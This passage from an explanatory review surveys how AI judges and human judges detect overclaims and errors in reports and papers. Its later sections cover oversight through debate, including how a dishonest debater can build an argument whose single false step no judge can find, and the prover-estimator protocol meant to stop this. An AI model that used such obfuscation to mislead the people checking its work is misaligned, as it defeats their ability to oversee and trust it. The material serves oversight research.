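To replace the annotators, Zhao and colleagues trained a model called LogicJudge on about 30,000 comparisons in which three strong models had all picked the same winner, regardless of which report came first. In testing, LogicJudge chose the same winner as the human majority in both orders for 73% to 75% of pairs across three sets of questions. Existing models did almost as well. On the smallest set, with 102 pairs, Qwen3-Max matched the human majority on only one pair fewer.

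### Comparing how two reports reach their conclusions

*CompareDR* makes the reports' arguments explicit before the judge compares them. A language model lists each report's claims and labels them as reported inputs, assumptions, inferences, recommendations or qualifications. It also records which claims the writer uses to support, qualify or rebut others, and whether each supporting premise is necessary or only helpful. The model is instructed not to invent missing reasoning. In the bus report, the model should link the rise in trips to the causal claim but leave the fare cut unconnected, because the writer never relates the cut to the conclusion.

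For each comparison question, the model then finds the relevant claims in both reports, retrieves the original passages and lists up to three differences. The judge compares the reports using this material, once in each order. It also scores each report separately on requirements that don't need a comparison, such as covering the period the user asked about.

The judge requests an outside check only when the result could change a score. One report on removing alcohol from wine described a machine called a spinning cone column, but the study it cited was about a different process. After the check revealed the mismatch, the report's evidence score fell from 4 to 3 out of 5. Selective checking takes less work than testing every claim, but a judge is unlikely to request a check of a doubtful premise that it finds plausible.

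CompareDR's method matched a single reviewer's preferences on 69 of 80 pairs of reports (86.25%). There is no measure of how often a second reviewer would have disagreed. GPT-5.5, the model the method uses, matched 67 when it just read both reports and chose one, so the extra steps added at most two matches. Removing the results of the outside checks left the total at 69. The method also missed all seven ties. When judging which report had better evidence, it matched the reviewer only 59% of the time, the lowest rate among the five dimensions.

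### Why matching a preference proves less than finding a fault

Suppose one report on the bus lane makes the unsupported causal claim and is badly organised, while another is careful and well organised. A judge that notices only the organisation will choose the second report. A person who spotted the causal error will choose it too, so the test will count the judge as correct.

Preferences reveal even less when both reports contain the same overclaim, because neither a win nor a tie shows whether anyone noticed it. The human verdict can also be wrong. In DeepFact, specialists working alone mislabelled about four in ten planted claims, so a judge that catches a fault people missed could be marked wrong for disagreeing with them.

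When researchers plant a fault in a text, the correct answer doesn't depend on anyone's taste. They can test whether a judge marks the text down, whether it identifies the fault, and whether it objects to parts they didn't change. But planted faults may be easier to catch than natural ones, as they were in the maths solutions.

### Planted faults in reports

Zhao and colleagues sampled 300 reports and had Gemini 2.5 Pro make altered copies. Some copies had a fault in just one dimension, such as a causal argument with its warrant removed. Two people screened the copies to make sure the fault was noticeable but not absurd. A judge then compared each copy with the original and failed if it rated the damaged copy as equal or better on the affected dimension.

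DeepSeek-V3 failed most often on nearly every dimension. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Qwen3-Max did much better. OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length, more often failed to notice missing warrants and weak links between neighbouring passages. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it fills in the missing reasoning without stating it. If a report never explains how a bus lane would attract passengers, a judge that can easily come up with an explanation may not notice the gap. It then credits the report with an argument the report doesn't contain, whereas the methods with logic solvers at least state the premises they add.

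A second measure, the isolation rate, is a better indication of whether a judge found the fault. It is high if the judge marks the report down only on the damaged dimension. o3 had the highest rate, so when it penalised a fault, it usually lowered only the mark for the damaged dimension. Qwen3-Max penalised most of the planted faults but had the lowest isolation rate, because it also lowered marks on intact dimensions. It could tell that a report was worse, but its marks didn't show what was wrong.

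The test was easier than reviewing a single report because the judge had the intact version beside the damaged one. A model had also written the rubric after reading both versions, so the rubric could direct the judge to the altered passage. A reader of the bus report has no second copy that includes the warrant.

Zhao and colleagues also made copies that changed the presentation but not the argument. Padding the report with repetition won judges' preference most consistently. Adding headings and numbering sometimes worked too, as did relabelling existing statements as "evidence". Adding cautious wording had the least effect. LogicJudge was less affected by most of these changes, but it too was weaker against added length. A judge that favours long reports will do well in a preference test whenever the better report is also longer.

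CompareDR also includes a test with known changes. The test uses 40 reports and three revisions of each: one better, one worse and one equally good. People reviewed the editing plans and confirmed the results. A method passed if it scored the better of the original and the revision higher, or gave them similar scores when they were equally good. The table compares the full method with a version that used the same criteria but scored each report separately. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the three kinds of revision.

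| Method | Improvements recognised | Degradations recognised | Equal revisions recognised | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method, with comparisons | 32 of 40 | 19 of 40 | 26 of 39 | 64.2% |
| Each report scored alone | 6 of 40 | 14 of 40 | 29 of 39 | 37.8% |

Comparing reports clearly made the method more sensitive to changes, perhaps because rewriting one passage seldom changes a report's score on a five-point scale. But the method still missed more than half of the changes that made a report worse, and recognising those is the part of the test most like catching an overclaim.

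Comparing helped most with revisions aimed at readability, which matter least for inferences, raising accuracy from 24% to 84%. It raised accuracy from 48% to 57% for revisions aimed at reasoning and lowered it slightly for those aimed at evidence. All these figures may be somewhat high, because the researchers used the same revisions to choose how large a difference in scores should count as a change.

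### Claims that go beyond a paper's own results

Scientific papers often state the bold version of a finding in the abstract and present the evidence several pages later. In *RIGOURATE*, James, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can measure how far such claims go beyond the evidence. They collected 10,641 claims from the abstracts and introductions of 872 machine learning papers. Eight language models selected the relevant evidence from the rest of each paper, including figures and tables, and then scored each claim from 0 (fully supported) to 1 (clearly overstated).

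The eight models scored each claim from the paper alone, then again with each of its peer reviews. Adding the reviews, which were meant to bring in expert criticism, raised the scores by only 0.028 on average. The reference score for a claim in the test set is the average of all these scores, so it is mainly the models' opinion. As a check, two researchers rated 30 claims, and their agreement with the models' scores was 0.62 on a scale similar to kappa.

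James and colleagues also tested how closely other models could reproduce the reference scores. They mainly used the concordance correlation coefficient, which is 1 when two sets of scores are identical and falls if one is consistently higher or more erratic. The best untrained models reached 0.49. A small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, rose from 0.32 to 0.53 after training on the text and to 0.58 when it could also use figures and tables. The gains from training show that the panel's idea of overstatement is consistent enough for a model to learn. The only evidence on whether that idea is correct comes from those 30 claims.

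In a small demonstration, James and colleagues showed that the scores depend on how strongly a claim is worded relative to its evidence. They reworded one claim from a paper about how a language model's internal representations move during training, while keeping the evidence the same. The version beginning "We formally prove" scored 0.85, because the paper contained experiments but no proof. A cautious version, which called the movement "one of several dynamics", scored 0.1.

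Both scores are sensible, but a model could produce them from the strength of the wording alone. The opposite test would keep the wording and change the evidence. "The lane caused the rise in trips" should get a lower score if the report includes data from similar routes with no lane, and a higher one if it has only a before-and-after count.

Overclaims can also appear when a model summarises a study that was careful. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They looked for three ways in which a summary can broaden a result:

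- It drops the quantity or group, so that a finding about some patients becomes one about patients in general.
- It moves the result from the past tense to the present.
- It turns a description into a recommendation.

"Trips rose by 10% after this lane opened" could become "bus lanes increase ridership", which does the first two, or "cities should build bus lanes", which does the third.

Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion of this kind, as did 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them. Telling it to avoid inaccuracies raised the number to 80. Claude models broadened results the least, and their summaries of abstracts didn't differ significantly from the originals. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries of full medical articles with summaries that experts had written for a medical journal's digest. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times higher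 in the models' summaries.

The count includes any wording broader than the source's, even when the evidence justifies it. For example, it includes changing "the drug reduced pain" to "the drug reduces pain", which is reasonable if the trial was large and well run. The newest models in the study date from early 2025, so the rates may be different now. Still, the result for the accuracy instruction suggests that asking a model to be accurate may not make it more careful.

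### Rejecting a misleading claim for the right reason

A judge can also reject an overclaim without finding what is wrong with it. *Beyond Verdicts* (Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou, 2026) tested this with 84 false or misleading health claims, each of which misrepresented a real study it cited. Experts at a fact-checking organisation had explained the error in each claim. The models read each claim and the study it cited, gave a verdict and explained it.

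To compare the explanations, GPT-5 broke each one into separate arguments. Each argument consists of facts about the study, a premise explaining why those facts don't support the claim, and one of nine types of fallacy, such as generalising from too few cases. A model's argument matched an expert's if it named the same fallacy and its other parts had roughly the same meaning. The last column of the table shows the share of all 84 claims that the model rejected with a matching argument.

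| Model | Rejected the claim without the study | Rejected the claim with the full study | Gave an expert's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84.9% | 74.6% | 32.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.1% | 73.4% | 15.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 44.6% | 8.3% |

The last column makes the models look worse than they were, because a claim can be wrong for several reasons. Ghafoor and colleagues checked whether each unmatched argument was faithful to the study, relevant, and sufficient to reject the claim. Counting the unmatched arguments that passed, between 80% and 87% of each model's arguments were acceptable. In one case about hydroxychloroquine, the expert objected that the claim generalised too hastily. One of the tested models made the same objection and added that the claim left out relevant evidence, which was also a fair point. The check was fairly weak, though, because the three tested models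 judged relevance and sufficiency themselves, and one researcher alone judged faithfulness to the study.

The first two columns are more worrying because all three models rejected more claims when they had no study to read. Without the evidence, they couldn't check the inferences drawn from it, so they must have relied on what they already knew about the topic or on a general suspicion of such claims. The experts' reviews are public, and the models may have seen them in training. The two conditions also used different instructions, so access to the study may not explain the whole drop in rejections.

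All 84 claims were false or misleading, so a model that rejected everything would have scored 100%. Without true claims, the test can't distinguish judges that find errors from judges that reject claims too readily. The problem would be worse for conclusions drawn from new research, because a judge has no earlier fact-check to recall and has to find the error in the argument.

### Finding errors in whole papers

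Reviewing a whole paper is harder, because nobody tells the judge which claim to examine. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, including errors in statistics, causal inference and how far the results generalise. General-purpose models and two commercial reviewing tools then commented on the papers, and a judge model checked which comments described a planted error.

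GPT-5.5 found the most errors, 71 of the 100, and the weakest tool found 30. Different systems found different errors, and together they found 93. Litvak also cites a University of Chicago study in which the best system found 71.6% of the errors planted in papers from eight subject areas.

The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. Litvak had removed one paper's statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, along with the details of the plan they had registered in advance. Without these, a careful reviewer would ask whether the researchers had run many analyses and published only the ones that worked. Similarly, if the bus report left out the fare cut, nothing in the text would look wrong, so a reviewer would have to ask what else had changed that month.

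The models found nearly all of the errors in Litvak's first set, and making the test harder required deleting text as well as inserting mistakes. A score on planted errors therefore depends heavily on how they were planted. Skill also varies with the kind of error. Refine.ink, a commercial tool, was among the best at finding statistical errors but among the weakest on causal inference and generalisation, the two categories closest to overclaims.

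Natural errors avoid this problem but are harder to collect. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on 26 mathematics and computer science papers with 29 known errors in equations or proofs, and the model found more than half of them without any special system around it. Those errors are wrong steps in derivations, so finding them is little evidence of whether a model would notice a conclusion that is too strong. Another difficulty is that researchers often tell the model to look for errors. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) notes that two studies of withdrawn papers did this and didn't test whether an ordinary AI review would mention the errors.

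Litvak didn't measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, and nobody checked whether the ones that matched no planted error were right. False alarms are a serious risk, and pooling several systems combines their false alarms as well as their discoveries. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026), three open models read published articles from eight journals and reported "clear errors" in most of them. One model, Gemma 3 27B, reported them in almost every article. The number of articles faulted depended much more on the model than on the journal.

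A judge like that would catch nearly every overclaim, but its warnings would be useless. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) uses a better design: it plants 357 errors in 30 papers and separately measures false alarms on clean copies. Its four categories are general issues, mathematics, numbers and citations, with no separate category for overclaims.

### Overclaims in papers that had passed their checks

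Nguyen and Bagci (2026), in *ScientistCrew*, studied overclaims directly, though on a very small scale. ScientistCrew is a team of 30 AI agents that writes a paper from a study's code and results. One agent keeps a list of the claims the data support and how far each extends. Another, the claim auditor, compares the finished paper with that list.

To test the auditor, Nguyen and Bagci rewrote six claims in one paper so that they went beyond the evidence. For example, they extended a result on one dataset to both datasets, and described a difference as statistically significant when it wasn't. The auditor flagged all six in each of three runs. It flagged only two of the untouched claims over the three runs, but this is weak evidence about its false alarm rate, because the system had already approved those claims.

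The auditor did worse on overclaims that nobody had planted. Two people checked five finished papers, two by ScientistCrew and three by a single AI agent. They found one wrong number among 618, but five sentences that claimed too much. One abstract stated that mislabelled training data makes "linear classifiers" less accurate, but the study had tested only one kind, logistic regression. The auditor caught three of the five overclaims. It also flagged 24 of the 173 sentences that the two people had accepted, so only about one in nine of its warnings was correct.

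The sentence about linear classifiers had passed because the auditor matched it to a supported claim about logistic regression and overlooked the wider wording. When the same auditor read the paper without the list, it flagged the sentence. A claim-by-claim checker can fail in the same way if it finds a source on the right subject but doesn't check whether the claim is broader than the source.

Nguyen and Bagci therefore had the agents also list what the study had not tested, such as other linear classifiers. The auditor had to give a verdict on every sentence that used one of those broader terms, or a word such as "all" or "every". With these rules, the auditor caught four of the five overclaims and flagged 21 of the accepted sentences. The researchers wrote the rules after seeing which sentences people had objected to, so the improvement needs testing on new papers.

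The same approach would help with the bus report only if its list included the right entry. "Bus lanes in other cities" is easy to think of, and it would catch a claim that bus lanes increase ridership everywhere. Catching the causal claim would require "a bus lane without a fare cut", which is much harder to think of.

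## Can an argument be judged by people who each see only one step?

People who each see only one step of an argument can together reject some bad arguments, but they accept others, usually because they overlook missing evidence. Model judges catch more errors when they examine a text part by part, but in some long arguments nobody can find the wrong step, even when they know there is one. A proposed remedy, prover-estimator debate, is supported by a proof, but the first attempt to train models with it failed.

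### Why split an argument between judges

AI systems already produce arguments too long for one person to follow. A program could check the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof, but not a long report on how a city should spend its transport budget. If people could each judge one small step, a group might be able to check an argument that no member could follow in full. The group might even check an argument in a field none of them knew, because each person would only have to decide whether one claim followed from a few others.

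Ought, a research organisation, tested this idea in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Saunders, Rachbach and colleagues, 2020). An expert read a film review by the critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it, such as that the film takes a progressive view of gender relations. The expert had to be at least 90% sure that this root claim was true, or at least 90% sure that it was false. Either way, the expert then built the best case for it, in the form of a tree:

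- The root claim rests on several subclaims.
- Each subclaim rests on short quotations from the review.

A second expert, who had also read the review, challenged the steps with rebuttals that could only be quotations. For example, a rebuttal could quote a passage showing that a supporting quotation meant something else in context.

The judges had not read the review. Some saw the root claim, its subclaims and the rebuttals, and estimated how likely the root claim was if all the subclaims were true. Others saw one subclaim with its quotations and rebuttals, and estimated how likely that subclaim was to be true. At least four people judged each step.

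Ought accepted a root claim only if every step in its tree passed. This rule would wrongly reject a claim that had one weak step but also a second, independent line of support.

### Results by depth

The experts built 51 trees, and the 49 that received enough judgements on every step had 2,722 judgements in all. Ought also tested two simpler versions of each argument. Judges saw only the root claim at depth 0, and saw it with quotations for and against it at depth 1. The full trees, with subclaims, were depth 2 and had about four steps each.

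In this table, precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, and recall is the share of true claims that were accepted. The rows for depths 0 and 1 cover all 51 trees, and the row for depth 2 covers 49.

| Depth | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% | 100% | 8% |
| 1 | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% | 82% | 36% |
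| 2 | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% | 91% | 42% |

The perfect precision at depth 0 comes from only two accepted claims. Judges who saw no evidence did about as well as if they had rejected every claim, which would have been right 51% of the time. Quotations helped, but the results don't establish that adding subclaims helped further. Judges got one more tree right at depth 2 than at depth 1, out of two fewer trees.

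The figures also make the method look better than it is, because Ought chose its settings after seeing the data. One setting determined which judgement of each step to use, from the most sceptical to the most generous, and the other set the threshold it had to exceed. For each depth, Ought picked the pair that accepted the most true claims while keeping precision above 80%. At depth 2, this meant using almost the lowest judgement of each step with a threshold of 23%, so in effect one very sceptical judge could get a claim rejected. With the middle judgement and a threshold of 75%, precision fell to 60% and accuracy to 55%.

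The results depended so heavily on the settings because the judges disagreed widely about the same steps. They also tended to believe what they read. For most steps, their average judgement was above 50%, even when the expert considered the claim false.

No group of judges saw a whole tree or a whole review, so the experiment can't show how much the splitting reduced accuracy. Ought's own staff wrote the claims and the arguments, and chose claims that suited small trees. Ought hoped to move on to deeper trees and eventually to whole collections of books. Commenting later on *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (Evans, 2020), a post announcing the study, Wei Dai wrote that the results didn't seem very conclusive and that he had found no newer update.

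### The film banned in China

One false root claim was that the reviewer was glad that a film's political statement had reached the world despite a ban in China. The expert supported it with four subclaims, given here in shortened form:

1. The reviewer stresses what the film says politically about Chinese history.
2. The reviewer stresses its criticism of Chinese Communism.
3. The reviewer describes how politically charged its reception was.
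4. The reviewer is excited that it is spreading in spite of the ban.

A judge who assumes that all four claims are true will probably accept the root claim. But none of them explains why the reviewer was excited. The reviewer was pleased that people would see the film's artistic treatment of history, not its political statement. The argument needs another premise, that the reviewer wanted people to see the film's politics, and that premise is false.

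Ought studied errors like this one using a more lenient pair of settings than in the table, under which the judges accepted nine false claims. In eight of the nine, they had overlooked missing evidence. Eight also involved a step that was too complicated, such as one that turned on a fine point of wording. (Ought's accuracy figures for these settings imply eight false acceptances, one fewer than its list contains.)

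The second expert could see what was wrong with the argument about China but had no way to tell the judges. A quotation can prove that a review contains something, but the expert would have had to quote the whole review to prove that it contains no praise for the film's politics. The expert could have exposed the gap with one sentence in their own words, pointing out that no subclaim gives the reason for the excitement. Ought proposed allowing such rebuttals but had not tested them.

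### Evidence that no quotation can carry

Sometimes the review contained the refuting evidence, but it was too scattered to fit in a step, which had room for only about 200 characters of rebuttal, while a review could run to 5,000. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the reviewer called the activists "rich kids" and "slumming brats", meaning to insult them as immature adults. Other details made their age clear, including that one of them had finished college.

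In Ought's description of this pattern, a claim of this kind is more than 60% likely given the quotation alone but less than 10% likely given the whole review.

The same limit led judges to reject true claims. They rejected 12 under the lenient settings, and the evidence for six of them was indirect or ambiguous. For example, a reviewer can show admiration for a film by describing its scenes with care over a whole paragraph, without praising it in any single sentence. Mistakes by the experts who built the trees contributed substantially to eight of the 12 rejections.

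Rebuttals repair one weakness of checking steps in isolation. A judge who sees only the premises of the causal claim would not see the bus report's fare cut, but a rebuttal could quote it. A rebuttal could not quote the trip counts from similar routes, because they are missing. If the three conflicting costs supported different subclaims, no judge would see all three unless the second expert noticed the conflict and quoted them together.

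### The weakest-step rule with model judges

Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, apply a similar rule to mathematical proofs. A language model checks each proof several times, and they reject the proof if any check reports a serious error. In the version they prefer, the model first checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter. When checking a half or a quarter, the model still receives the whole proof for context but looks for errors only in that part.

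The table compares this with reading the whole proof once or twelve times. Balanced F1 is high only if a method both catches faulty proofs and accepts correct ones.

| Method | Balanced F1, GPT-5 mini | Balanced F1, Qwen3 30B | Cost per proof, GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reading of the whole proof | 78% | 52% | $0.006 |
| Twelve readings of the whole proof | 87% | 77% | $0.071 |
| Whole proof, then halves, then quarters | 85% | 79% | $0.014 |

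Most of the improvement in accuracy came from checking the proof more times and treating any objection as correct. Checking the proof in parts was about as accurate as reading it in full twelve times, at a fifth of the price. Taking a majority vote across the readings didn't help, because most of them tended to miss the same error and outvoted the one that found it.

Rejecting an argument whenever any checker objects works only if false alarms are rare. If each check wrongly objected to 2% of sound passages, and the mistakes were independent, 87% of sound reports would be rejected after 100 checks. In a test on 300 olympiad-level proofs, GPT-5 mini accepted 92% of the correct ones, but only 86% when it also checked their parts.

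Some of those rejections were justified. Huang and colleagues reviewed 20 cases in which GPT-5 mini had rejected a proof labelled correct. In ten of them, the model had found a critical error that the human graders had missed, and only four of its objections made no sense. Of 20 objections from the weaker Qwen model, 18 made no sense.

These results probably apply better to reports with explicit errors than to reports with missing evidence. A gap in a proof lies at a particular step, and every judge could compare that step with the full proof. Ought's judges had no full text to compare with, and the flaws they were looking for did not lie at a particular step.

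### Judging a step or the whole report

*Time to REFLECT* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) compares having a judge model score a whole text with having it score single steps or passages, using deep research by AI systems. A language model inserted one fault into either the record of a system's research or its final report, and people confirmed that the fault was there. The judge scored the original and the altered version separately, and succeeded only if it gave the original a higher score.

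| Judge model | Research record: whole → steps | Final report: whole → passages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 37.1% → 55.7% | 38.0% → 55.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.1% → 55.4% | 32.5% → 56.9% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.0% → 21.4% | 39.5% → 45.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.7% → 20.0% | 14.5% → 34.0% |

Every judge did better on the smaller pieces. Part of the gain probably comes from the scoring, because one altered sentence may not change the score of a long report, and a tie counted as a failure. Part may come from the stepwise condition showing judges the altered step, whereas a real checker wouldn't know where to look. Even with these advantages, the best judge failed on more than 40% of the faults.

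Judging smaller pieces helped most in finding faults that lie in one place, such as a passage that leaves out evidence. Judges that read everything were better at noticing that a report had drifted off its topic, or that the system had reflected only superficially on its findings. No single step reveals either fault. A checker could use both kinds of reading, as the method for proofs does by starting with the whole text.

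### A flaw that nobody can locate

In all these experiments, someone who had read everything could point to the fault. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described a harder case, the obfuscated arguments problem, which they had encountered in experiments where people debated physics questions. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument for a wrong answer in which an equally skilled opponent could not find the mistake. The opponent knew the answer was wrong and that at least one step must therefore be false, but each step, taken alone, was probably true.

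A mathematical example shows how it can happen. Suppose someone multiplies two huge prime numbers and publishes only the result. A quick test proves that the published number is not prime, but no known method finds the two primes efficiently on an ordinary computer. A dishonest debater who wants to argue that it is prime can divide the numbers from 2 up to its square root into ten ranges and make ten claims:

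- No number in the first range divides it.
- No number in the second range divides it, and so on.

Exactly one of these claims is false, and neither debater knows which. If the judge asks for details of one claim, the dishonest debater can divide that claim's range into ten again. After three rounds there are 1,000 small ranges, and a judge who follows one path at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching the false one.

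The weakest-step rule fails here because no step looks weak. As in the lottery paradox, each of the ten claims is likely to be true, so careful judges would pass them all and accept a conclusion that is certainly false. The honest debater would need to do more than object that there must be a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest debater can make the same objection to any long, correct argument. In both cases, the judge would see a complicated argument, an opponent who doubts it, and no step that anyone can show to be wrong.

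### Betting on the estimates

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, remove the need to find the mistake. One AI system, the prover, answers a question and divides its argument into subclaims. Another, the estimator, only has to say how likely each subclaim is. The prover then chooses a subclaim and bets that the estimate for it is too low or too high. The chosen subclaim becomes the topic of the next round, in which the prover divides it again. In the last round, a person judges a claim small enough to check directly, and the bet pays:

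payoff to the prover = bet × (judgement − estimate)

The bet is 1 for "too low" and −1 for "too high", and the judgement is 1 for true and 0 for false. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains.

In the example with ten ranges, the estimator can give each claim a 90% chance. Suppose a person could judge the chosen claim straight away, and the prover bets that 90% is too low. The table leaves out the rewards from earlier rounds.

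| Prover | If the chosen claim is true | If the chosen claim is false | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dishonest, with one false claim that it can't locate | Gains 0.1, nine times in ten | Loses 0.9, one time in ten | 0 |
| Honest, with ten true claims | Gains 0.1 every time | Never happens | 0.1 |

The dishonest prover gets no reward on average, even though the estimator never found the false claim. An honest prover facing the same estimates gets a positive reward.

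An estimator could try to cheat by rejecting the conclusion while calling every subclaim almost certain. The protocol prevents this by also rewarding the prover when the estimates in one round are inconsistent with the estimate from the round before. If ten subclaims are each 99.9% likely and together entail the conclusion, the conclusion must be at least 99% likely, so an estimator that had rated the conclusion near zero would lose a lot.

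### Arguments that can survive small errors

The honest prover's advantage shrinks as arguments get longer. If a conclusion depends on 1,000 true subclaims, an estimator can reject it while giving each subclaim a 99.9% chance of being true. The honest prover then gains only 0.001 per bet, and the protocol would need roughly 1,000 debates to distinguish it from a prover hiding one false claim.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require honest arguments to be stable. Suppose that no subclaim has more than a probability ε of being wrong. The argument is stable to degree ρ if, however those errors are related:

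probability that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

A low ρ means small errors do little harm. An argument that needs all of its 300 steps has a ρ of 300, because errors in different steps add up if they never overlap. The paper's example of a stable argument is a claim that most studies find a drug effective. If 200 of 300 studies support the drug, critics would have to overturn 50 of the 200, or a quarter, to remove the majority. That gives a ρ of 4, and it would still be 4 with 3,000 studies in the same proportions.

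By this standard, a causal claim about bus lanes would be fragile if it rested on one comparison route and more stable if it rested on the majority of 30 cities. But many correct arguments are unstable, including most long proofs, and the protocol will reject them if the prover can't find a stable version. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future systems could check mathematical subclaims in Lean and reserve this kind of debate for claims that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence.

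### The theorem and its limits

The theorem sets a minimum payoff for an honest prover and a maximum for any prover. With d for the depth of the argument:

honest prover's average payoff ≥ 1 / ρ^(d+1)

any prover's average payoff ≤ share of questions answered correctly / ρ^(d+1) + η

The minimum applies when the argument is stable and the prover knows the right answer to every subclaim. The maximum applies even to unstable and deliberately obscure arguments, if the estimator plays well enough. The remaining error, η, can be made arbitrarily small by giving the estimator enough computation. If ρ is 4 and d is 2, an honest prover earns at least 1/64 on average, while one that answers half the questions correctly earns at most 1/128 plus η. Training a prover to maximise its payoff therefore rewards correct answers.

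That is a guarantee about incentives averaged over many questions. It doesn't tell a judge whether the argument in one particular debate is right.

The theorem also proves that a good enough estimator exists without providing a way to build it. The construction in the proof needs the true answers at every step, and computing them is infeasible. The bound on the estimator's size contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per round. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. An argument from 300 studies would therefore need many rounds with a few subclaims each, and would have to stay stable when divided that way.

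The human judgements at the end are assumed to be correct. If people consistently misjudge some kind of small claim, as Ought's judges did with missing evidence, the debate will reward the prover for exploiting the mistake. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list such systematic errors as a problem for future work.

An earlier preprint defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong. The July 2026 version corrects this by using the probability of each subclaim by itself instead of its probability given the others.

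### The first attempt at training

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small language models to play the two roles in debates over answers to questions about long passages. Larger models stood in for the human judge. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% without a clear upward trend. The prover usually lost its bets, and its behaviour barely changed during training. Models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did no better than the original 1-billion-parameter models.

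A sample debate suggests why the method failed. The prover's subclaims drifted away from the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator assigned probabilities close to 50% to nearly everything. A test using models that can't divide a claim into relevant parts can't show whether betting on the parts works. Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the incentives and the training method rather than to scale, but they also list the models' size among the likely causes. Much stronger models are now available, so the result is weak evidence about what the protocol could do with them.

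The debates were also too shallow to contain the long chains in which a flaw can go unnoticed, and nobody planted hidden flaws to test for this. Guan and Hou recommend adding such tests only once the estimator can give reliable probabilities in ordinary debates.
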